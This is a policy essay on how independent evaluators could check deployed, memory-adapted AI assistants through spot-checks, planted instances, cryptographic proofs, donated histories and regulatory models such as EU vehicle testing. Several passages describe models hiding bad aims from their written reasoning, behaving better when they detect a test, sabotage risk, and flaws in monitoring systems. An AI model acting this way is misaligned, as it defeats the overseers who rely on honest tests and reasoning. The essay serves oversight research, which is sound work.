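The groups could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic, and the company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, its own confidential information and anything that might help people break its usage rules. Its staff read every category before release and altered or removed those that described how users had got around safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), this affected 1.9% of Stanford's categories, 3.33% of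 Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's, and under 5% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic told the groups what it had changed and why. Few categories were affected, but an evaluator studying weakened refusals would particularly want to see them.

Anthropic also did not hire anyone to check whether the categories were accurate. The outside audit was about privacy, and gave the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from the categories. The lab identified nobody, but it linked one category to a popular open-source project because the description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic plans to require many more users per category in future studies.

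### Why wording errors were hard to catch

Claude gives an answer even when a conversation offers little basis for one. Anthropic warns that if a question asks for a criticism of every conversation, Claude will find something to criticise even when the assistant behaved well. A person who read a few of the conversations would quickly notice the problem, but the researchers could see only the finished categories.

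Anthropic's own teams deal with this by rewriting their questions over several weeks. Outsiders couldn't, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare Claude's answers with the text. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Anthropic's data, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when Claude applied them to Anthropic's users. Anthropic withheld all the results for one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled Claude, and the 3.33% figure for Oxford excludes that question.

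A large sample does not protect against such errors. With 250,000 conversations, the standard error of a share near 50% is only about 0.1 percentage points. But suppose an assistant gives improper help in 0.1% of those conversations, or 250, and Claude flags all of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or about 2,500. Only 9% of the flagged conversations would then contain improper help, and an outsider couldn't tell which ones.

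Anthropic had earlier found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their category, but it had checked only questions about a conversation's topic, not those about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. It advises against using the open-ended categories to measure how common a harm is. METR partly addressed the problem for its own question by having Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, then comparing the estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. An evaluator who wanted to count harmful answers would need a similar set of conversations that people had already labelled.

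### What the pilot can say about adapted instances

The pilot analysed past conversations without testing any instances, so the results can't show how a user's assistant would respond to a dangerous request that the user never made. They also can't show how one assistant changes as its memory grows, because each study drew its own random sample of conversations. Anthropic says it would revisit its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows users over time.

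Rare failures would probably go unnoticed as well. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations would appear two or three times in a sample of 250,000, likely too few to form a category. The sample would also exclude the drug-discovery firm because it is a business customer.

Anthropic's software can record simple facts about a conversation, such as the number of messages. If it were modified to also record how much saved memory Claude had loaded, an evaluator could compare refusal rates for users with a lot of saved memory and users with none, which tests of the base model can't do. However, the two groups may also make different requests. To isolate the effect of memory, the developer would have to freeze copies of real instances, ask each one the evaluator's questions with and without its saved memory, and return only the scores. That would be a commissioned test of adapted instances,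 and nobody appears to have published one.

### Reviews of the developer's own tests

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls a review of a developer's tests a confirmatory assessment and distinguishes it from an assessment in which outsiders apply their own methods. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) also lists methodology reviews as a kind of outside assessment. Such reviews make most sense when a test is too expensive for an outsider to repeat, as was the case with OpenAI's attempt to fine-tune gpt-oss-120b into a dangerous model.

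METR (2025) reviewed that attempt within limits OpenAI set. Its recommendations had to propose additional tests or better ways to draw out dangerous capabilities. They also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall abilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights. The time limit suited a company preparing a release, but it would have ruled out a recommendation to let an agent accumulate notes for months and then retest it.

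A review can also lead the developer to correct its own report. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage (harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe). METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion but disputed parts of the argument. An earlier draft of the review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version, written after Anthropic revised its report, raised three significant and nine minor ones. One remaining objection was that training might have taught a model to pursue bad aims without mentioning them in its written reasoning, which is where Anthropic looked for them in its tests.

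### When the developer only attests

METR couldn't check everything its conclusion depended on, so it sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 had relied partly on OpenAI's answers to a similar list. METR asked Anthropic whether any of the model's training would quietly reduce a dangerous capability, and whether METR had seen the model's raw reasoning. It also asked about unusual features it didn't know of, such as learning during use or notes shared among many instances. A test of the base model could miss how a model with such features behaves after it has learned from use or accumulated notes.

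Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out incriminating thoughts. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Even an honest developer can give a wrong attestation if it hasn't looked closely enough, and METR didn't accuse Anthropic of lying.

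METR also tried two checks that took little effort. It asked Anthropic to let Anthropic employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also arranged interviews with employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had completed only one by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into its models, and it could not publish the checklist answers.

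Outsiders can test some attestations later. After METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring in summer 2026, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two groups had not verified the fixes. They could check them by repeating their attacks if OpenAI gave them access again. A claim about how a company trained a model two years ago is much harder to test.

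Under its 2026 agreement with OpenAI, Apollo Research may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted in thezvi. Readers then at least know that something is missing. When OpenAI does attest, the company takes responsibility for what might otherwise be one employee's remark. But OpenAI could also keep an awkward fact out of the report by refusing to attest to it. It has promised not to request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but the quoted terms include no such promise about attestations.

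Whoever holds a part of an adapted instance should be the one to attest to it. Anthropic, for example, can attest to which version of Claude it supplied to Amazon, but not to what a Bedrock customer's notes contain.

### Re-running a random part of the results

An evaluator can check a commissioned test without repeating all of it. If 5% of the reported results are false and the evaluator re-runs 60 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false result is

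1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%.

The number of checks an evaluator needs for a 95% chance of finding at least one false result is roughly three divided by the share of results that are false. If 1% are false, the evaluator needs about 300 checks, since 60 would find one only 45% of the time. If 0.1% are false, the evaluator needs about 3,000.

If an assistant scores just above a danger threshold, its developer may need to falsify very few results to report a score below it. Suppose the threshold is 50% and the assistant answers 306 of 600 dangerous questions correctly, or 51%. The developer can report 299, or just under 50%, by marking seven correct answers as wrong. A random check of 60 answers would catch at least one of the seven only about 52% of the time. The evaluator can do better by re-running only questions the developer reported as answered wrong, since the developer has no reason to exaggerate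 the danger. Randomly checking 60 of these 301 would catch at least one false result about 79% of the time.

The calculation assumes that an honest re-run always gives the same result. Language model output is usually partly random, and small differences in hardware or software can change an answer even when the random choices are fixed. Suppose 3% of honest results change on a re-run. One mismatch then doesn't prove that the developer reported false results, because an honest developer would have at least one among 60 re-runs about 84% of the time. If the evaluator accuses the developer only at five or more mismatches, it will wrongly accuse an honest developer about 3% of the time, but it will catch a developer with 5% false results only about half the time.

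The re-run also has to use a frozen copy of the instance, which the developer must keep. If the evaluator can't have the copy, it could watch the developer's staff repeat the test or ask for a re-run in an enclave. A second set of answers from the developer's servers is weaker evidence, because the developer could alter those too, and in the experiments by Goyal and colleagues outputs alone didn't reveal swapped responses.

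Random checks don't work if the developer knows which instances the evaluator can inspect. Suppose the developer reports results for 10,000 users' instances, but only 300 of those users have agreed to a re-run. It could report those 300 truthfully and falsify any of the others, and the evaluator could re-run all 300 without finding a false result.

One solution is for the evaluator to choose the users after the developer submits its results, and only then ask their permission. If one in ten agrees, the evaluator has to ask roughly 600 people to get 60 checks. But people who have misused their assistants will probably refuse, so the checks would provide little evidence about whether the developer's results for those users are accurate.

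### Planting instances with known answers

An evaluator can also plant instances whose behaviour it already knows. It could open ordinary accounts, give them notes that weakened refusals in its own tests, and see whether the developer's report lists those instances as unsafe. If the developer hides a fifth of its bad results at random, an evaluator that plants ten instances will find at least one missing with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

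The method depends on the developer not recognising the planted instances. If it recognises nine in ten and reports those truthfully, each planted instance has only a 2% chance of exposing it, and the chance that at least one of ten does so falls to 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Recognition is a realistic problem because a new account with eight months of notes and no ordinary conversations looks suspicious, as do ten accounts paid for with one card.

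The plants also have to be among the instances the developer tests. In its privacy analysis of the pilot, Anthropic considered whether an outsider could skew a study by planting conversations. It judged this impractical, partly because the planted conversations would have to be picked at random from a very large volume of traffic. An honest evaluator would have the same difficulty. If Anthropic sampled 250,000 conversations from 250 million, an evaluator who had planted a thousand could expect, on average, one of them to be in the sample. The evaluator could ask Anthropic to include the planted conversations, but then Anthropic would know which ones they were.

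Planted faults can also be too easy to find. To show that it could detect bad behaviour, Anthropic cited trials in which auditors examined a model deliberately trained to have a hidden fault. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. It said their success showed little about whether Anthropic would notice something subtle or rare. A useful set of planted faults for the drug-discovery firm would therefore include an assistant that misbehaves only on one unusual class of compounds.

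### Signed logs and cryptographic proofs

Random checks work only if the developer can't change its results after learning which ones the evaluator will examine. A signed log makes such changes detectable. The developer records each result with a hash of the previous record, signs the records, and gives the evaluator the last hash before the evaluator chooses its sample. If the developer later alters a record, the hashes no longer match. The log can't show that a record was true when the developer wrote it, or that the developer didn't run the whole test several times and log only the best run. To prevent repeated runs, the evaluator could issue new questions at a set time and require the results soon afterwards.

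A cryptographic proof of inference goes further by showing that a particular model produced a particular answer. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. After the model answers, the developer computes a proof that the answer follows from those weights and the prompt. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights. The developer could commit to an instance's notes in the same way, so the evaluator never has to read them.

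The drawback is that the proofs are slow to produce. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proofs for 600 answers would take 150 hours on one machine, and one for each of 250,000 conversations would take about seven years. If proving time grows in proportion to model size, a model ten times larger would take about ten times as long. Newer methods are probably faster, and many machines can share the work, but nobody appears to have published figures for proving a full safety test on a frontier model.

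Proofs are much more practical when combined with random checks. The developer could log all 600 results and prove only the 60 that the evaluator picks, which would take 15 hours at the 2024 speed. This would also avoid the problem that honest re-runs can differ, as long as the proof covers the random choices the model made. An enclave can give similar assurance with far less computation, but the evaluator then has to trust the chip maker. Neither a proof nor an enclave can show that the tested copy matches the assistant in use.

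### Penalties for false statements

Checks deter a developer from cheating only if the consequences of being caught outweigh what it gains by cheating. Regulators that let carmakers test their own vehicles also rely on penalties. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. The fine alone would hardly deter it from hiding a result that would delay a major release, though the damage to its reputation might.

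Even a modest number of random checks can add a lot to the deterrent effect of Europe's large fines. Breaches of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models can draw fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company has a 5% chance of being caught, the expected fine is at most €30 million. If random checks raise that chance to 95%, the expected fine rises to as much as €570 million.

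These penalties do little about honest mistakes. SB 53 excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably cover an answer like Anthropic's about training pressure. Under US federal law, knowingly and wilfully lying to the government about a material matter is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That law could apply to answers a developer gives CAISI, but not to the same answers given only to METR.

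The drug-discovery firm could run an evaluator's test and misreport the score without clearly breaking any of these laws, because it isn't a frontier developer and would be dealing with a private organisation. A contract could partly fill this gap by requiring the firm to keep the frozen copy for a year, allow a set number of re-runs chosen by the evaluator, and pay a fixed sum if the results contradict its report.

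## Instances given by users or built by evaluators

Users can give an evaluator a copy of their assistant's memory or let the evaluator test the assistant in the user's account. Evaluators can also open ordinary accounts and build adapted instances themselves. These methods require little from the developer, although it can still close an account if questions asked through it break the developer's rules.

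### Getting a copy out of an account

According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans can request an archive of their chats and other account data, which can take up to seven days to arrive. Members of a Business, Enterprise or Healthcare workspace have to ask its owner instead.

In Europe, two legal rights support such requests. Article 20 of the GDPR lets people receive the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it on, if the company processes it by consent or under a contract. *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016), from the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, treats records of a person's activity as provided data. It excludes anything the company infers from those records, such as the results of personalisation, so a digest that ChatGPT writes from someone's chats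 is probably outside Article 20. The user can still request it under Article 15, the right of access to personal data. Companies have a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests, and the memory may have changed by then. Only individuals hold these rights, so the drug-discovery firm can't use them to get its adapter from the cloud host.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) allows a company to refuse an access request made solely to claim compensation later. As Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU* explains, the company has a high burden of proof, so a donor who wants to help a safety test should have little to fear from the ruling. The Commission's wider GDPR reform, proposed in 2025, could cause more trouble. Mondaq quotes wording that would let companies reject requests that abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection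 of their data". A company might argue that this covers requests made for research, and Verfassungsblog (2025) points out that researchers and journalists rely on the right of access. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, describes an opinion on the proposal that would allow refusal only where the person has an abusive intention.

Claude's memory is easier to copy. According to Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, users can view the exact memory available to Claude or ask Claude to write it out word for word. They can also use an import tool to paste in text from another assistant, from which Claude extracts the information it identifies as important. Anthropic calls the tool experimental and warns that Claude may leave out personal details unrelated to work.

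### Why a rebuilt instance may behave differently

Copying an instance's memory reproduces only part of the instance. ChatGPT can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and its rules for choosing what is relevant stay on OpenAI's servers. An export can't restore deleted chats, even if a memory from one of them survives. Customers often can't move a fine-tuned adapter off the service that hosts it.

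Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, tried to reproduce how ChatGPT forms memories, using chat histories donated by 80 people. When ChatGPT saved a memory, it sent the text to an internal tool, and the exported chats included those messages. The researchers recovered 2,050 memories from these messages, covering 65 of the donors. They then prompted and trained open-weight models to write the same memories from the same conversations.

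The imitations were about 60% semantically similar to the originals, which doesn't mean that 60% of them were right. Better imitations are probably possible, since the training examples came from only five users. But a similar note may still lack the detail that changes an answer. The recovery method may also work less well on ChatGPT's newer memory, which keeps revising a broad summary instead of adding items to a list.

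An evaluator could instead load a donated history into another product. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes a tool that accepts whole chat archives from ChatGPT or Claude, though it is not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The test would show how Gemini, rather than the original product, behaves with that history. Google also uses imported chats to train its models, so donors would have to agree to that use.

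### Testing in the user's own account

Testing the instance in the volunteer's own account is usually better, because the hidden summary, retrieval rules and connected apps are then the real ones. The volunteer signs in and enters the evaluator's questions while the evaluator watches, in person or by screen share.

OpenAI says ChatGPT's temporary chats never create or update memories, and that users can choose before each one whether it draws on their existing memories and instructions. An evaluator can therefore ask the same question with and without them, several times each way because answers vary, and leave the user's memory unchanged.

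OpenAI may use some safety-related context in rare, high-risk situations even in a temporary chat, so the comparison may be least reliable for the most dangerous questions. The questions also reach OpenAI's servers, so the volunteer should first switch off the setting that lets OpenAI train on her chats.

### What donation projects have collected

Existing donation projects have studied people's past conversations, which is easier than testing their assistants. *WildChat* (2024) describes one of the largest. Researchers put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with no account required, and asked users for permission to collect and release their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the project gathered 2.7 million turns, each a prompt with its reply.

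Anonymity may attract people who would never donate conversations under their own names. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some WildChat users wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content, which makes the collection useful for studying misuse. It is much less useful for studying memory, because few users return. In a later release with 2.6 million users, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (*Bowling with ChatGPT*, 2026) found that nearly 95% had only one conversation and that only 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity.

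Karnam and colleagues applied the same threshold when they recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The donated histories averaged 461 conversations over 714 days. Most donors probably did not expect a researcher to read their conversations when they wrote them, so the histories should reflect normal use better than WildChat does. The researchers asked donors to use their GDPR right of access, although about half lived in the United States.

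Many people drop out when researchers ask for their chat histories and work records. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,884 eligible people who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these, 767 (27%) completed the first study and donated their chat histories. The researchers later asked those 767 for their Prolific work records, and 425 agreed. The data were usable for 408 people, or 14% of the original group.

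The 425 people had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who gave only their chats. This is some reassurance about the second request, but the comparison leaves out the 2,117 people who never donated anything.

Donors handed over records that could embarrass them. Of the 408, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a paid study at least once, and the researchers confirmed 61 cases in which the study's visible instructions prohibited it. However, the second invitation didn't tell people that the researchers had chosen them because of their earlier donation, and the consent form mentioned only in general terms that researchers might link the records. An evaluator looking for dangerous assistants should tell people so, and they might then be less forthcoming.

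### Consent and payment

Donors may not know what is in their assistant's memory. In the histories that Dash and colleagues studied, ChatGPT had saved 96% of memories without an explicit request from the user, and 35% of participants had memories containing health information. An evaluator should therefore show donors as much of the memory as possible before asking for consent.

A donor also can't consent for the relatives and colleagues her assistant has notes about. Under the Working Party's guidelines, an organisation receiving someone's data may not use other people's details for its own purposes. The guidelines also recommend tools that let users leave those details out. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) collected full ChatGPT histories in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, using a script on each donor's computer to remove names and email addresses before upload. That works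 for a study of transcripts, but a test needs the memory intact. In a supervised test, the notes can stay where they are, and the volunteer can check each answer before the evaluator records it. If the account belongs to an employer, the employer must also agree.

Protecting donors' identities can make it harder for them to withdraw. In *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), the researchers kept no link between donors and their histories, so they couldn't delete a donor's history on request. Karnam and colleagues promised to delete everything within three years of finishing the project and not to share it with third parties. An evaluator can't use a collection held under those terms and would have to recruit its own panel.

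Karnam and colleagues paid up to $12 a person, including $5 for the conversations. That may persuade people who already do paid surveys, but probably not a chemist with a specialised assistant. Evaluators could pay experts more for their time, but the payment shouldn't depend on the result, because a bonus for dangerous findings would reward people for making their assistants dangerous.

### Building instances from scratch

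An evaluator that invents its users avoids most of these consent problems. It could open an account as a fictional night-shift nurse, have software chat as her for several weeks, and let the product form memories as usual. The hidden summary and retrieval rules would be real, as in a supervised test.

The donors in Karnam and colleagues' study averaged about 2,750 turns each. At 30 seconds a turn, software could replay a history of that length in about 23 hours. But OpenAI's background process also revises notes as time passes, and it can't do that properly if two years of conversation arrive in a day, so a slower build would be more realistic.

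Loading a synthetic history directly is even faster. Evaluators can put invented notes in the prompt, as Shao and colleagues did, or use an import tool, and then remove notes one at a time to find the cause of a failure. But they will find only the kinds of failure they thought to build, and they can't learn how common these failures are among real users.

### Terms of service and a safe harbour

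Evaluators also need to ask questions that developers don't allow ordinary users to ask. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven major developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for independent testing. Leading companies' terms prohibited much of this testing, including attempts to get past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Researchers who broke the terms risked losing their accounts or facing legal action. In a supervised test, the volunteer could lose their account, along with years of chats, because of a question an evaluator wrote.

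Stanford HAI proposes that developers commit to protecting good-faith testing, an arrangement known as a safe harbour, and wants policymakers to prioritise it. Many software companies already make such promises to people who look for security flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 calling for the same protection in AI. The access agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 don't meet this need, because they cover only evaluators the companies selected.

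Developers can reasonably object that attackers would claim to be researchers. A recognised evaluator could register its test accounts in advance, but the developer might then treat those accounts differently. To avoid this, the evaluator could give the developer only a hash of the account list before the test, and reveal the list if the developer suspends an account. The developer could then confirm that the account was on the list before the test began. The promise would also have to cover volunteers, since the developer could suspend their accounts too.

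### What a panel of 300 can show

Suppose an evaluator tests 300 instances chosen at random from ten million and finds none that are dangerous. If a share *p* of all instances is dangerous, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%.

The result therefore still allows about 100,000 dangerous instances among the ten million. To lower the bound to 100, the evaluator would have to test about 300,000 instances and again find none. Both bounds assume that the test recognises every dangerous instance. If it misses half of them, the bounds roughly double.

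People with something to hide will mostly not volunteer, so volunteers aren't a random sample. Suppose 1% of all instances are dangerous. Suppose also that 27% of ordinary users volunteer, the share that donated to Sehgal and colleagues' first study, but only 1% of the owners of dangerous instances do. Then about 0.04% of the volunteered instances would be dangerous. A panel of 300 volunteered instances would have about an 11% chance of including at least one dangerous instance, compared with 95% for a random sample of the same size.

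Leaving a few people out of a sample can also distort an average. Sehgal and colleagues found that 1% of the paid submissions they examined involved help from ChatGPT, but 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of those cases. Without these 21 people, the rate would have been 0.4%.

Panels are much better at finding changes that owners don't know about. Someone whose assistant has gradually stopped refusing harmful requests may never have noticed, and so would have no reason to avoid volunteering. If 5% of instances have changed this way, and the change doesn't affect who volunteers, a panel of 300 would include about 15 of them.

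An evaluator can refute the claim that adaptation changes nothing even with an unrepresentative panel. Suppose the evaluator tests all 300 instances with and without their memories, and 40 show a difference, with 32 refusing fewer harmful requests when they have their memories and eight refusing more. If memory had no effect, differences in either direction would be equally likely, and 32 or more of the 40 would refuse fewer requests with memory only about once in 11,000 such tests. Unusual volunteers wouldn't undermine this result, because the evaluator compares each instance with itself.

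Defenders of base-model testing could accept this result and ask evaluators to include such histories in future tests. With the owners' permission, evaluators could write synthetic versions of the 32 histories and test every new model with them before release.

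## How regulators inspect other privately held systems

Car regulators have tested privately owned cars for decades, because an older car can pollute more than the example its maker submitted for approval. Evaluators who test a volunteer's assistant are doing something similar. Regulators of online platforms, medicines, banks and nuclear sites must also examine things they don't own. Each has dealt fairly well with at least one obstacle that also arises in testing adapted instances.

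### Testing cars that people already drive

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new type of car in the European Union, and an authority grants this approval after testing an example. This resembles testing a base AI model, because people then assume that the cars on the road behave like the one tested.

Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since 1 September 2020 according to the European Parliament's summary, adds checks on vehicles after approval. The consolidated text (European Union, 2024) requires each member state to run at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country that registers 2.8 million vehicles must run at least 70 tests the next year, including 14 on emissions. National authorities can enter companies' premises, take samples, and demand access to software and algorithms.

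The European Commission also tests vehicles. It can choose new ones, which the manufacturer must supply for fair compensation, along with every setting needed to repeat the approval test. It can hire a laboratory, but not the one that did the original approval test. It can test a car that is already registered only if the registered holder agrees.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires manufacturers to test their customers' cars. EPA's *Manufacturer in-use verification testing requirements* require them to find cars through owners and lessees, some with at least 10,000 miles and others with at least 50,000. For a group of similar cars with more than 250,000 sales, the manufacturer tests four at the lower mileage and six at the higher one. It must test each car in the condition in which it arrives and can reject cars only for reasons on a fixed list. J. J.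 Keller (2024) reproduces a related rule that requires the manufacturer to record how many cars it rejected after the owner had responded positively. The EPA (1999) rule that set up the programme also provides for confirmatory tests at the manufacturer's expense.

A similar rule for AI could require OpenAI to recruit some users with three months of memory and others with two years, test their assistants without cleaning up the memory first, and report how many willing users it turned away. Reporting that number would make it harder for OpenAI to pick only the well-behaved instances.

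The sample would have to be much larger, though. A few cars can be enough because cars of one type are nearly identical, so a design fault usually affects them all. Adapted instances differ from one another, so a fault may affect only some of them. If it affects 1% of them, six tests have only about a 6% chance of finding it.

### How Volkswagen's diesels passed their tests

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable measuring equipment to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. They were working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the US limit, and a Volkswagen Passat at 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

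Both Volkswagens met the limit in a laboratory run by California's air regulator. Their software detected the standard test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully turned on the emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to fix them. California tested the repaired cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next diesel models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

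Type approval alone is weak evidence when the maker knows the test in advance. The American in-use programme already existed when Volkswagen sold these cars, but it didn't expose them either. Its tests followed standard laboratory driving cycles, so the software could recognise them in a customer's car as easily as in a new one. The road tests worked because the software didn't recognise that the cars were being tested.

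An evaluator could make the same mistake with a real adapted instance. Researchers have found passages in language models' reasoning that identify a task as a likely test, and a model may behave better when it detects one. If the evaluator gives a chemist's assistant a list of standard benchmark questions, the results may show only how it behaves when tested. It would be better to phrase the questions as the chemist would and mix them into her ordinary work.

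Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies that check their own work, given the record of that approach in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are, in their view, not yet feasible. If they are right, no current audit of an AI developer could be guaranteed to catch software like Volkswagen's.

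Cars are also much easier to borrow. The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission, and they could measure a car's exhaust without learning anything private about its owner. The drug-discovery firm's assistant, by contrast, contains the firm's unpublished research. In-use vehicle testing is a good model for choosing what to test, but it offers little guidance on protecting confidential information.

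### Orders to open databases and algorithms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, deals directly with private data. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These rules will soon apply directly to an AI service, because the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

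Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (Council of the European Union text) gives vetted researchers access to platforms' internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study "systemic risks", such as harm to public health or elections. Researchers apply to a national coordinator, which orders the company to provide the data if they qualify. For ChatGPT, the coordinator is Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. According to its page *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, requests must be limited, necessary and proportionate.

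The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue only that it has no access to the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information. It must also propose another way to meet the researchers' need, and the coordinator decides within another 15 days. A duty to propose an alternative would be useful in an AI law, because a developer that refused to release users' memories would have to offer something else, such as a test on its own servers. However, the exception for data the company can't access would excuse the developer from supplying anything it can't reach in a customer's cloud account.

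The Act became law in 2022, but researchers could not request non-public data until 29 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms* (2025). Seiling, Ohme and colleagues (2025) welcomed the new rules because access would no longer depend on platforms' goodwill. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot with officials, warned that significant practical barriers remained.

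The Commission has stronger powers than the researchers do. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff, and require access to a company's IT systems and algorithms. They can also inspect other businesses that may know about a suspected breach, which could include a cloud host. Article 72 lets the Commission order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, keep documents, and work with outside experts the Commission appoints.

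In January 2025 the Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommender system, told the company to preserve records of future changes, and asked for access to some of its APIs. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. It had also reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok over researchers' access. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. They had totaled €870 million by the time the Commission designated ChatGPT, including €550 million against AliExpress in July 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

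It is less clear how far these powers extend to ChatGPT's memory. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. They also note that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat service, and think the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can examine the functionalities behind ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable".

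If the broader reading is right, an Article 72 order for "databases" could plausibly include stored memories. The Commission would still need to connect the order to a duty in the Act, which would be easier for an assistant whose memory led it to encourage a teenager's self-harm than for one with hazardous knowledge of chemistry. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but no right to run someone's assistant. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites, a question it can answer from records of past behaviour.

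### Sending the question to the data

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) monitors approved medicines without collecting patients' records. In 2007 Congress told it to build a system for this monitoring, and the full version, called Sentinel, began in 2016. Insurers and health systems keep their own records but convert them to a common format, so that they all use the same tables and codes for prescriptions and diagnoses.

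When the FDA has a question, Sentinel's coordinating centre turns it into a program and sends it to the data holders. Each holder runs the program behind its own firewall, checks the output and usually returns only totals. US health privacy rules allow this for public health purposes without each patient's consent. The data holders take part under contracts, so the FDA does not need to order them to open their databases.

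In an early case in 2012, the FDA used Sentinel's pilot system to compare dabigatran, a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older drug, warfarin. It found no sign of a higher bleeding rate with dabigatran, but the comparison adjusted little for differences between the patients who took each drug. Two years later the FDA published a more careful study of more than 134,000 older patients, which found more bleeding in the stomach and intestines with dabigatran but fewer strokes and deaths. A system that returns only totals can give a precise answer to a badly framed question, as Anthropic found in its usage-data pilot.

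That pilot was structured much like Sentinel, with one company holding all the data. Extending it to many companies would require a common format for AI memory, which does not exist.

Sentinel also counts events that have already happened, whereas an AI version would have to send a test to each firm, run it on the firm's own assistant and return the scores. This is technically plausible, but a hospital that reports side effects is usually giving evidence about another company's drug, while the drug-discovery firm would be giving evidence about its own assistant. The evaluator would therefore need random re-runs or an enclave, which Sentinel mostly operates without.

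### Examiners who can read customers' files

Bank examiners come closest to having the access that an evaluator of adapted instances would want. In the United States, examiners of national banks can look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Teams of examiners work at the largest banks all year. Examiners read loan files, which contain customers' private financial information, without asking each customer for permission.

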